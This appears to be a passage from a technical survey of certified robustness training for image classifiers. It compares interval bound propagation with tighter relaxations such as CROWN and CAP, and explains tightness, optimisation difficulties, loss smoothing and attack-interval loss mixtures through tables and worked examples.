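Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with IBP alone and with their time-limited complete solver. The table gives both verified errors, with the error under PGD for comparison. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Test | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, solver | Difference | Error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 0.69 | 2.11% |
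| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% | 0.05 | 3.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 0.16 | 6.12% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% | 0.13 | 10.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 | 45.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 | 65.23% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 1.75 | 32.46% |

On MNIST at radius 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more of the 10,000 test images than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it certified 590 more, so the network trained for the smaller radius had looser bounds.

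The solver's figures are also upper limits, because Gowal and colleagues counted undecided images as errors. The true error lies between the last column and the solver's figure. On MNIST at 0.4, this range is 4.5 points, and some of it could be slack that neither verifier removed. Verified error also measures only whether each image passes. An image with a large margin passes even if its bound is loose, so similar verified errors don't prove that the intervals are narrow.

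Gowal and colleagues examined the intervals directly in a toy network with two inputs, three hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. They trained it on 13 random points in a square, at least 0.08 apart. They then densely sampled the box around one training point and plotted the outputs with the rectangle that IBP computed. The rectangle was far too large early in training but later fit the true set of outputs more closely. This is one box in a tiny network, so it illustrates the process but is weak evidence about image classifiers.

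### Worse results from a usually tighter method

Zhang and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks with IBP, then verified them with IBP, CROWN and the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. CROWN and CAP, which are usually tighter, did worse than IBP, although they should do at least as well if IBP is nearly exact on these networks.

| Test | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, CROWN | Verified error, CAP |
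|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 7.37% | 24.17% | 45.37% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 16.76% | 99.57% | 99.98% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

All three methods are sound, so the lowest figure in each row is the closest to the true error. The networks are at least as robust as IBP proves them to be, but the other two methods fail to prove this much robustness.

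The cause is how the relaxations treat an unstable ReLU, one whose input ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u. CAP and CROWN both use the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) as the upper bound. For the lower bound, CAP uses a parallel line through the origin, while CROWN uses a line of slope 1 through the origin if u > −l and a flat line at zero otherwise. A sloping lower line drops below zero for negative inputs, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. IBP's lower bound is exactly zero.

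If the margin is 0.5 + h1 + h2, where h1 and h2 are ReLUs whose inputs vary independently from −0.9 to 1, its lowest value is 0.5, and IBP computes this exactly. CROWN uses a lower bound of −0.9 for each ReLU, which gives a lower bound of −1.3 on the margin. CAP bounds each ReLU from below with a line of slope 0.53, which gives −0.45. Because both bounds are negative, neither CROWN nor CAP certifies the image.

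The looseness can build up with depth. Relaxations that use no interval bounds compute each hidden layer's range from the same linear bounds, so excess width in one layer widens the ranges in the next and makes more units look unstable. In an ordinary network, these relaxations are usually still tighter than interval bounds because they keep track of inputs that several units share. IBP training reduces the slack that comes from ignoring those shared inputs, so the relaxations have less to recover.

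Lyu and colleagues traced the problem to badly chosen lines. They showed that IBP is a special case of CROWN and proved that, with a rule they call the tight strategy, CROWN is never looser than IBP. A verifier can also compute both bounds for every unit and keep the better one, so its result is never worse than IBP's. Full CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory for a single CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer network, so Lyu and colleagues developed a version that needs less memory because it traces bounds back only one layer at a time. It gave tighter bounds than IBP even on IBP-trained networks.

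### Measuring tightness

Mao and colleagues, in their 2023 work on IBP training, measured the intervals instead of the verdicts. Their measure of tightness, τ, is the ratio of exact to computed width that they also studied in untrained networks, so τ = 1 means that IBP is exact. For a network of linear layers without ReLUs, both widths have simple formulas:

exact half-width = |W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1| ε

IBP half-width = |W_L| ⋯ |W_2| |W_1| ε

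Here ε is the vector of input half-widths. The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each matrix first, which prevents this cancellation.

In the earlier network with an adjustable weight a, the margin's exact half-width is 2ε and IBP's is 2ε(1 + a). The tightness is therefore 1/(1 + a), which rises from 0.5 to 1 as a falls from 1 to 0.

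With ReLUs, the exact range takes too much computation to find for large networks. Mao and colleagues therefore use an infinitesimally small box, in which no unit switches between on and off. They leave out the inactive units and apply the linear formulas to the rest. They tested this approximation against the true tightness of a small three-layer network on MNIST, computed with a complete solver. The average error was at most 0.5% for radii up to 0.05 and 2.2% at radius 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the approximation overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.

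### What exact bounds require of the weights

In a linear network with one hidden layer, each input reaches each output along one path through each hidden unit, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact for every input box if and only if, for each input-output pair, no two of these products have opposite signs. Nonnegative weights are sufficient for this but not necessary.

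The condition severely restricts what a network without zero weights can compute. If brightening either of two pixels raises the score for "4", then for any other class, brightening either pixel must raise the score or brightening either must lower it. With d inputs and d outputs, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs of the inputs' overall effects on the outputs can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

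If each hidden unit has a nonzero weight on only one input, and no two units share an input, there is only one path from each input to each output. No contributions can then cancel, so IBP is exact whatever the output weights are. This arrangement requires as many hidden units as inputs, which suggests why tight networks benefit from width and sparse weights.

If the data vary in only k directions, a layer of k units can compress an image and a second layer can restore it without loss, but the interval bounds widen in the process. For a randomly oriented compression of a high-dimensional input, Mao and colleagues showed that IBP multiplies the half-width of the box by about 0.64k on average. The smallest possible box around the exact result also grows, but only with the square root of k. For k = 100, the half-width grows by a factor of about 64 with IBP and about 8 with the smallest possible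 box.

### How width, depth and radius affect tightness

Mao and colleagues used IBP to train convolutional networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 2/255. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers, then rose in deeper networks. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then dropped. Extra layers normally help a network fit its training data, so they took the drop in certified share as a sign that requiring tight bounds restricted the deeper networks too strongly.

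Widening the seven-layer network worked better. As its width grew from half to 16 times the usual, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, with diminishing returns, while tightness slowly fell. The gains on test images were small. Doubling the width raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.85% to 56.18% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 19.46% to 19.92% on Tiny ImageNet, but lowered it from 34.17% to 33.98% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Small fully connected networks gained far more. On MNIST at 0.1, widening six hidden layers from 100 to 400 units raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, even though tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

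The training radius has the largest effect on tightness. In a three-layer network on CIFAR-10, tightness under IBP training rose with the radius, reaching 0.98, whereas PGD training barely changed it. Mao and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear networks. Under certain assumptions about how quickly the exact and computed widths change with the weights, a small gradient step that reduces the gap between the interval loss and the clean loss cannot lower the tightness τ, to first order.

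The next table compares training methods on one four-layer network for CIFAR-10. COLT trains with a tighter relaxation instead of interval bounds. IBP-R trains mainly on attacks and adds interval bounds as a weak penalty. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier papers. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Accuracy, 2/255 | Tightness, 8/255 | Accuracy, 8/255 |
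|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 / – | 0.007 | 69.3 / – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 / 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 / 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 / 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 / 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 / 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 / 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 / 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 / 31.0 |

A tightness of 0.001 means that IBP's intervals are a thousand times too wide. After IBP training, they are about 2% too wide at 8/255 and about 25% too wide at 2/255. This agrees with Gowal's comparison, although the networks differ. There, the solver improved on IBP far more at 2/255 than at 8/255.

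### The price in capacity and clean accuracy

In the table, clean accuracy falls as tightness rises, at both radii. At 2/255 the tightest network also has the lowest certified accuracy, so IBP training at this radius makes the bounds tighter than a good verifier needs. Mao and colleagues tested this by shrinking the box that SABR propagates, starting from the full box, which is equivalent to plain IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, both accuracies improved until the box was 40% of full size, by which point tightness had dropped below 0.5. Extra tightness helps certified accuracy more often at larger radii. With the three-layer network, it reduced certified accuracy at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255) and increased it from 0.01 upwards.

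Gowal and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of small networks trained with IBP on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that most of the weights were close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity, which makes larger networks preferable. But the relaxation of Wong and colleagues produced even sparser filters, and PGD training also made them sparser than ordinary training did.

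Because some units die during training, Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a parameterised ramp function that leaves units in a greater variety of states. They reported better certified results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

Interval-bound training lowers clean accuracy slightly on MNIST and severely on harder images. This table gives the clean errors that Gowal and colleagues measured, with their reduced ImageNet in the last row.

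| Test | Ordinary training | PGD training | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.65% | 0.70% | 1.66% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 5.13% | 6.18% | 14.82% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16.66% | 15.54% | 29.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16.66% | 20.33% | 50.51% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.84% | 51.52% | 84.04% |

On ImageNet, IBP certified 6.13% of the images, compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer. The IBP-trained network was still the first with a meaningful certificate on that dataset.

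Some of the higher clean error comes from robustness itself, which can reduce accuracy, rather than from tight bounds. The PGD column gives some idea of how much, but the networks are not equally robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the PGD-trained network had an error of 75.95% under attack and the IBP-trained one 65.23%. A larger PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues had lower errors than both, with 12.70% on clean images and 52.96% under a somewhat weaker attack. Much of IBP's loss of clean accuracy therefore seems to come from making robustness provable rather than from resisting known attacks.

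### What interval bounds allow in principle

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives another example of two ReLU networks that compute the same function but get different bounds from IBP. The function falls linearly from 1 to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1. For the input interval [0, 1], IBP gives an output range of [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

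They then proved that a suitable network always exists. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and let δ be any positive number. There is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the set,

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n♯(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B, and n♯(B) is the interval that IBP computes. If a network classifies some images robustly with a little margin to spare, another network therefore exists that computes nearly the same function and that IBP can certify on those images.

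The proof cuts f into thin horizontal slices and approximates each with a network made of small plateaus on a grid. Each slice's output is clipped, so IBP cannot overestimate it by more than the slice's height, and at most four slices contribute error. This construction is impractical for images, since the grid for MNIST would have 2^784 cells even with only two cells per pixel. Baader and colleagues offer no training method and leave open how large the network must be. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves a similar theorem, in which IBP's output comes within δ of the tightest possible box.

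### What interval bounds rule out

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that no feed-forward ReLU network allows IBP to certify all three of the points −2, 0 and 2 at every radius below 1. The points have labels −1, +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is its prediction. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their boxes stay separate at all of these radii.

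The argument is by contradiction. Such a network's output would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network maps two different inputs to the same value, some smaller box strictly between them has an IBP output range that includes that value. Some interval strictly inside −1 to 1 would therefore have an output range that includes zero, and IBP could not certify the point 0 at any radius large enough to cover that interval.

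The network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes 1 − |x| and classifies all three points correctly at every radius below 1, but IBP can't certify it at all of those radii. For inputs within r of 0, IBP treats the two ReLUs as if both could reach r at once, so its lower bound is 1 − 2r and it certifies only radii below 0.5.

The two theorems are compatible because the network can be chosen after the radius is fixed. At radius 0.99, the function 1 − |x| stays at least 0.01 away from zero on all three boxes, so Baader's theorem with δ = 0.005 gives a network that IBP can certify at that radius. The same argument works for any other fixed radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. Standard tests fix the radius in advance, so the three-point theorem alone does not explain low certified accuracy on them, although Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for the gap between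 certified and ordinary accuracy.

Their result for networks with one hidden layer applies even when the boxes are far apart. It uses the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and requires the network to output exactly −1 or +1 at each point. For any radius α above 0 and up to 1, IBP cannot certify any such network on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. This rules out 9 or more points at α = 0.5 and 25 or more at α = 0.1. Each change of label needs ReLUs that bend the function, and these stay active at all later points in one direction. Their slopes largely cancel in the function but add up in the interval bounds. More layers can remove this obstacle, since Baader's construction can certify the labels of any finite number of these points at any fixed α below 1.

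## Why tighter bounds in training do not always help

Training on linear relaxations such as CROWN and CAP often produces better certificates than training on interval bound propagation (IBP) at small radii, but IBP tends to do better at larger ones, even though the relaxations usually give tighter bounds on an ordinary network. In *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples* (2021), Lee, Lee and colleagues trained the same small CIFAR-10 network on three kinds of bound and certified each trained network with the bound used to train it. The table gives the verified errors.

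| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.39% | 50.15% | 48.50% |
| 4/255 | 62.80% | 64.47% | 61.88% |
| 6/255 | 68.79% | 71.04% | 69.03% |
| 8/255 | 70.95% | 75.37% | 73.02% |
| 16/255 | 78.26% | 84.42% | 82.07% |

*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) reports the same reversal on MNIST. With a fully connected network at radius 0.1, CAP certified 92.5% of the test images and IBP 89.5%. At radius 0.3, CAP certified 64.2% and IBP 74.0%.

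They also proved that a perfect optimiser would never produce this result if one relaxation were always at least as tight as the other. With the weights that give the looser relaxation its highest certified accuracy, the tighter relaxation certifies all the same images, so its own best weights must do at least as well.

The theorem applies to few pairs of relaxations. It doesn't cover CROWN or CAP against IBP, because both can be looser than IBP on an IBP-trained network. It does cover hBox against IBP. hBox tracks affine layers and active ReLUs exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. It is never looser than IBP, yet training with it certified only 57.0% of MNIST test images at radius 0.3, 17 percentage points less than training with IBP. For this pair, at least, gradient descent must be failing to find good weights that exist.

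### How CROWN-IBP combines the two bounds

CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a tight relaxation only where it is cheap. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run IBP forward to get an interval for every hidden unit and a lower bound m_IBP on each margin.
2. Use the intervals to enclose each unstable ReLU between CROWN's two lines.
3. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units. Replace each unit by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative. Substitute the previous affine layer and repeat until only the pixels remain.
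4. Set each pixel to whichever end of its interval makes the result lowest. This gives a second lower bound, m_CROWN.

In the earlier two-input network at ε = 0.2, both ReLUs are active, so the backward pass recovers the margin 2·x1 − 1.5 and its exact minimum of 0.1, while IBP gives a lower bound of −0.3.

The backward pass takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class, whereas full CROWN repeats it for every hidden unit. Even one pass per class requires a lot of computation when there are many classes, so Xu and colleagues introduced loss fusion in 2020, which bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each margin first. Kaulen and colleagues did not use loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because CROWN-IBP generally performed better there without it.

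The training objective mixes the two margin bounds and puts the result into the usual κ objective:

m = (1 − β) · m_IBP + β · m_CROWN

L = κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (cross-entropy computed from m)

For any β from 0 to 1, m is a weighted average of two valid lower bounds, so it is also a valid lower bound. In the example, β = 1/2 gives a bound of −0.1, which is below the true minimum of 0.1.

In most tests, Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up, so training ended on plain interval bounds (IBP). They measured the average difference between the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds as the radius rose. The CROWN-IBP bound was much tighter at first, but the difference shrank almost to zero as the network adapted to IBP. In the earlier comparison of κ schedules, CROWN-IBP's best verified errors were 7.02% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 66.94% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, both lower than IBP's.

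Keeping β at 1 throughout training helps at small radii but hurts at large ones. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, Lee and colleagues report a verified error of 46.22% with β fixed at 1 and 52.26% with β falling to 0. On MNIST at radius 0.3, Jovanović and colleagues certified 75.4% of the images with a convolutional network trained at β = 1 and 86.6% when β fell to 0. Plain IBP certified 86.8%, so even using the tight bound only early in training helped little.

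Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and lowered it to 0 elsewhere, without tuning either value. The automated search by Kaulen and colleagues in 2026 supports both choices. The final β strongly affected certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the best values were high at 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255.

### Do tight relaxations shrink the weights too much?

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation, in which training on a linear relaxation keeps the weights so small that the network loses capacity. The previous section's example shows how this could happen. For the margin 0.5 + h1 + h2, IBP finds the true minimum of 0.5, while CAP gives −0.45. If the weights and biases feeding the two ReLUs are multiplied by s, CAP's bound becomes 0.5 − 0.95s, so training on CAP can certify the image by shrinking s below about 0.53. The true minimum stays at 0.5 for every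 s, so shrinking s adds no robustness, but it weakens the signal that h1 and h2 carry. IBP's bound does not depend on s, so training on it does not push s down.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect by training a four-layer MNIST network while raising the radius from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. They tracked the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit of the second convolutional layer, which limits how much the layer can widen an interval. Under CAP training, this sum did not grow and began to fall slightly at a radius of about 0.2, while the verified error rose. Under CROWN-IBP, the sum kept growing and the verified error did not rise much.

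This is one layer of one small network, and smaller weights could be a result of poor training as well as a cause. Zhang and colleagues suggest a deeper cause. IBP's calculation is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth that takes the images x − ε and x + ε as inputs and outputs margin bounds. Standard optimisers handle such networks well. A linear relaxation requires a more complicated calculation, so gradient descent may tighten it in the simplest way, by shrinking the weights.

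### A rougher loss surface

Lee and colleagues and Jovanović and colleagues both looked for the difficulty in how a bound responds to changes in the weights. A single unit from Jovanović and colleagues illustrates both accounts. Let y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is the only adjustable weight. For w between −1 and 1 the true minimum of y is 1, and the relaxations give these lower bounds:

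| w | IBP | CAP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 1 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

CROWN's bound drops from 1 to almost 0 as w passes zero, because CROWN switches the unit's lower line from slope 0 to slope 1. The gradient does not reflect this drop. Just to the right of zero, it points towards larger w, even though a tiny step to the left would restore the bound to 1. CAP's bound, (1 + w²)/2, has no jump, but its slope changes continuously and reverses sign at zero.

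Lee and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of smoothness. They write the upper bound that a linear relaxation places on an output as g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b, where g contains the slopes with respect to the pixels and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. They derive a limit on how much the loss gradient can change between two training steps, and this limit grows with the change in g. IBP uses only flat lines, so its g is always zero and the terms that depend on changes in g vanish.

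A higher limit on how much the gradient can change does not prove that it does change more, so an experiment on CIFAR-10 also measured the change. The radius was raised to 8/255 over 120 epochs, and the measurements recorded how much the loss varied along the gradient direction and how far apart successive gradients were. IBP's loss varied little throughout, while CAP's and CROWN-IBP's varied much more. IBP had the highest loss early in training, at 1.64, compared with 1.20 for CROWN-IBP at β = 1 and 0.85 for CAP, but it finished with the lowest verified error of the three.

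A further test used a bound designed to be both tight and smooth. It uses IBP for the hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP does, but chooses the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines with one gradient step that tightens the final bound. This step tends to push the slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother. In the small CIFAR-10 network, the verified error was 49.42% at 2/255 and 69.70% at 8/255, lower than IBP's at both radii. A variant that set all those slopes to zero had a smooth loss but looser bounds, and it performed worse. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough. The successful method also changed the bound's tightness, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of smoothness.

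Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee's theory assumes a degree of continuity that CROWN, CROWN-IBP and hBox lack. They split the problem into two properties:

- A relaxation is continuous if its output bounds never jump as the weights change. IBP and CAP are continuous.
- Its sensitivity is the highest degree, in the worst case, of the polynomials needed to express the output bounds when the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient. Higher degrees allow more local optima in which gradient descent can get stuck.

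IBP has a sensitivity of 1, so its bounds are piecewise linear in δ. CAP's sloping lines contain the ratio u/(u − l), where both ends of the interval depend on δ, and each further layer combines many such ratios. For a network with five affine layers, each 400 units wide, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of more than a trillion on the degree, though the actual surface may be much simpler.

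The table compares the relaxations. Tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on a normally trained MNIST network. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training on each relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
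| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| CAP | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP is the only relaxation with both favourable properties, and it performs best. But any other property unique to IBP would explain this equally well, and the two properties do not predict how the other relaxations rank. CROWN-IBP lacks both but beats CAP, which lacks only one. The gap between hBox and IBP on the MNIST convolutional network also depends on the training settings. With half the learning rate, it shrank to 0.7 percentage points (85.9% for hBox and 86.6% for IBP), and with half the training data, hBox was slightly ahead.

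In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues varied the number of jumps directly. They loosened IBP by widening the intervals before each ReLU. The continuous version moved each end outwards by a fixed amount ω. The discontinuous versions moved it by an amount that climbed from 0 to ω and then dropped back to 0, F times per unit of the bound's value. The discontinuous versions are always tighter than the continuous one, and about as tight as each other. The table gives average certified accuracy over four runs on MNIST at radius 0.3.

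| Version | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| F = 1 | 81.8% | 78.3% |
| F = 10 | 80.8% | 75.6% |
| F = 100 | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| F = 300 | 79.0% | 24.9% |
| F = 1,000 | 57.0% | 11.3% |

The tighter bound gives better results despite its discontinuities when there are few jumps, but training gets worse as jumps are added, until the network gives the same answer for every input. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of existing relaxations, but the size of the gradient is still a confounder. Between jumps, the altered bound changes 1 + ωF times as fast as the original. At F = 1,000 and ω = 2, this multiplies the gradient by 2,001 at every ReLU layer, which could ruin training by itself.

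Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations. For example, always setting the slope of CROWN's lower line to 1 removes the jump in the middle of the unstable range but creates another where the unit becomes inactive. Extending the sloping line to inactive units removes that jump too, but makes the bound much looser. None of the modified relaxations beat IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

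Another option is to keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss computed from it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss at the weights θ by its average over randomly perturbed weights:

L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + noise) ], with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ.

They proved that the average has no jumps and is infinitely differentiable, provided the original loss does not grow too quickly. In the one-weight example at w = 0.1, CROWN's bound is 0.1 and its slope is +1, which points away from the better region. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 changes the slope to about −1.6, because some perturbed copies of w land on the other side of the jump, where the bound is 1. Gradient ascent on the smoothed bound therefore moves w back across zero. Too small a σ leaves bad local minima in place,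 while too large a σ can flatten the loss or move its minimum.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues tried two ways to estimate it. The first, policy gradients with parameter-based exploration (PGPE), perturbs the weights in opposite directions, compares the two losses and averages over many such pairs, so it needs no gradients of the bound. The second, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradients at a few perturbed points.

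The networks trained with PGPE were very small, with about 5,000 to 7,000 weights, and were all certified with the same complete verifier. The table gives certified accuracy for IBP and for CROWN, which is called DeepPoly in the paper.

| Test | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
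| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

The two columns for ordinary training show that the paradox does not depend on certifying each network with its own training bound. With PGPE, CROWN beats IBP in all four tests, as the optimisation explanations predict. Part of this reversal comes from IBP doing worse with PGPE than with ordinary training. The PGPE runs started from PGD-trained networks, whose interval bounds are typically very loose, and the runs at the two smaller radii did not raise the radius gradually. Both choices probably hurt IBP more than CROWN. At the two larger radii, ordinary IBP training remained the best of the four methods.

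PGPE is also slow. With 256 perturbed copies per step, it explores only 128 directions in a space of thousands of weights, and some runs took more than a week on eight GPUs. RGS needs only two perturbed copies and was up to 40 times faster, which made larger networks feasible. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights gave these results:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
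|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.92% | 45.36% |
| CROWN | 65.43% | 53.16% |
| MTL-IBP | 67.03% | 53.81% |
| CROWN with RGS | 67.88% | 54.91% |

Most of the gain over IBP came from CROWN without any smoothing, and RGS added 1.75 points of certified accuracy. In a wider network with 1.25 million weights, CROWN with RGS certified 59.34% of the images, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP.

It is not clear why RGS works. In the one-weight example, the slope of CROWN's bound is 0 to the left of the jump and 1 to the right, so an average of these slopes is never negative and cannot move w back across the jump. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not generally recover the smoothed gradient of a discontinuous loss. RGS may therefore help by avoiding narrow local minima, which would suggest that the problem is sensitivity more than discontinuity. Adding noise to the weights does not help every method,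 since RGS lowered IBP's certified accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 from 91.23% to 90.46%.

CROWN's heavy use of compute limits this approach. Training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with CROWN and RGS takes 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch. The full 160 epochs take about 350 GPU-hours, compared with one hour for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS only doubles CROWN's training time, so a faster form of smoothing would not solve the problem. Balauca and colleagues could not train the standard seven-layer network this way. With that network, MTL-IBP certifies 63.24% at 2/255, more than any of their smoothed networks.

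At large radii, IBP kept its advantage even over training with smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the five-layer network could be certified on 25.25% of the images after training on CROWN with RGS and on 29.12% after IBP training. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii require stronger regularisation than CROWN provides, perhaps because large perturbations leave many more units unstable and make certification harder. Zhang and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, that tight relaxations regularise too much. Both could be partly right if the kind of regularisation matters. CAP may shrink weights without making the network easier to certify, while IBP training removes the cancellations and unstable units that make certification hard.

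Training an IBP-trained network further on CROWN with RGS raised certified accuracy from 87.71% to 88.69% on MNIST at radius 0.3, and from 29.12% to 29.25% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on both. Balauca and colleagues compared these networks with their starting points, not with IBP networks trained for just as long, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

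## Using an attack loss in place of the clean loss

Tight relaxations bring the training loss closer to the true worst-case loss but make it harder to optimise. Most recent methods keep the interval bounds and offset their overestimate of the loss with an attack. The interval loss is never below the true worst-case loss and the attack loss is never above it, so a value between the two can be closer than either. Like the mixture with the clean loss, this value is not an upper bound, so a verifier, usually one much stronger than IBP, has to prove robustness after training.

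### Three mixtures and a definition

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, propose three mixtures with a single coefficient α between 0 and 1. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, averages the two losses:

L = α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (attack loss)

CC-IBP, for "convex combination", averages the margins first and then computes one cross-entropy from them:

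m_j = α · (IBP's lower bound on the margin over class j) + (1 − α) · (that margin at the attacked image)

L = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j) )

Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to

L = (interval loss)^α · (attack loss)^(1−α).

De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets three conditions:

- L_α lies between the attack loss and the interval loss for every α from 0 to 1.
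- L_α changes continuously with α and increases with it.
- L_0 is the attack loss and L_1 is the interval loss.

Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore moves from pure attack training to pure IBP. All three mixtures meet the definition. For CC-IBP, the attacked image lies in the box, so its margins are never below IBP's bounds, and any average of the two lies between them. At the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than either of the other two.

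α is the weight of the interval loss, so it corresponds to 1 − κ in the older mixture with the clean loss. But α = 0 still trains for robustness, whereas κ = 1 gives ordinary training. Gowal and colleagues also changed κ during the ramp-up, while α stays fixed.

Fan and Li had already used the MTL-IBP formula as a baseline in 2021, with α = 0.5. They trained the network in stages, and IBP certified 26.22% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 8/255. With the same α, De Palma and colleagues reached 34.64% under IBP. They attribute the difference to Fan and Li's staged training and to their own use of Shi and colleagues' initialisation and penalties.

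### The mixtures on the worked network

In the two-input network at ε = 0.2, the margin is 2·x1 − 1.5, so a single gradient step of 0.2 moves x1 from 1 to 0.8, the worst point in the box. The attack loss therefore equals the true worst-case loss of 0.644. The interval loss is 0.854, so MTL-IBP at α = 1/2 gives 0.749, which overestimates the worst-case loss.

Attacks on real networks often miss the worst point. Suppose this one stops halfway, at x1 = 0.9, where the loss is 0.554:

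| α | MTL-IBP | CC-IBP | Exp-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.554 | 0.554 | 0.554 |
| 0.25 | 0.629 | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| 0.5 | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.688 |
| 0.75 | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
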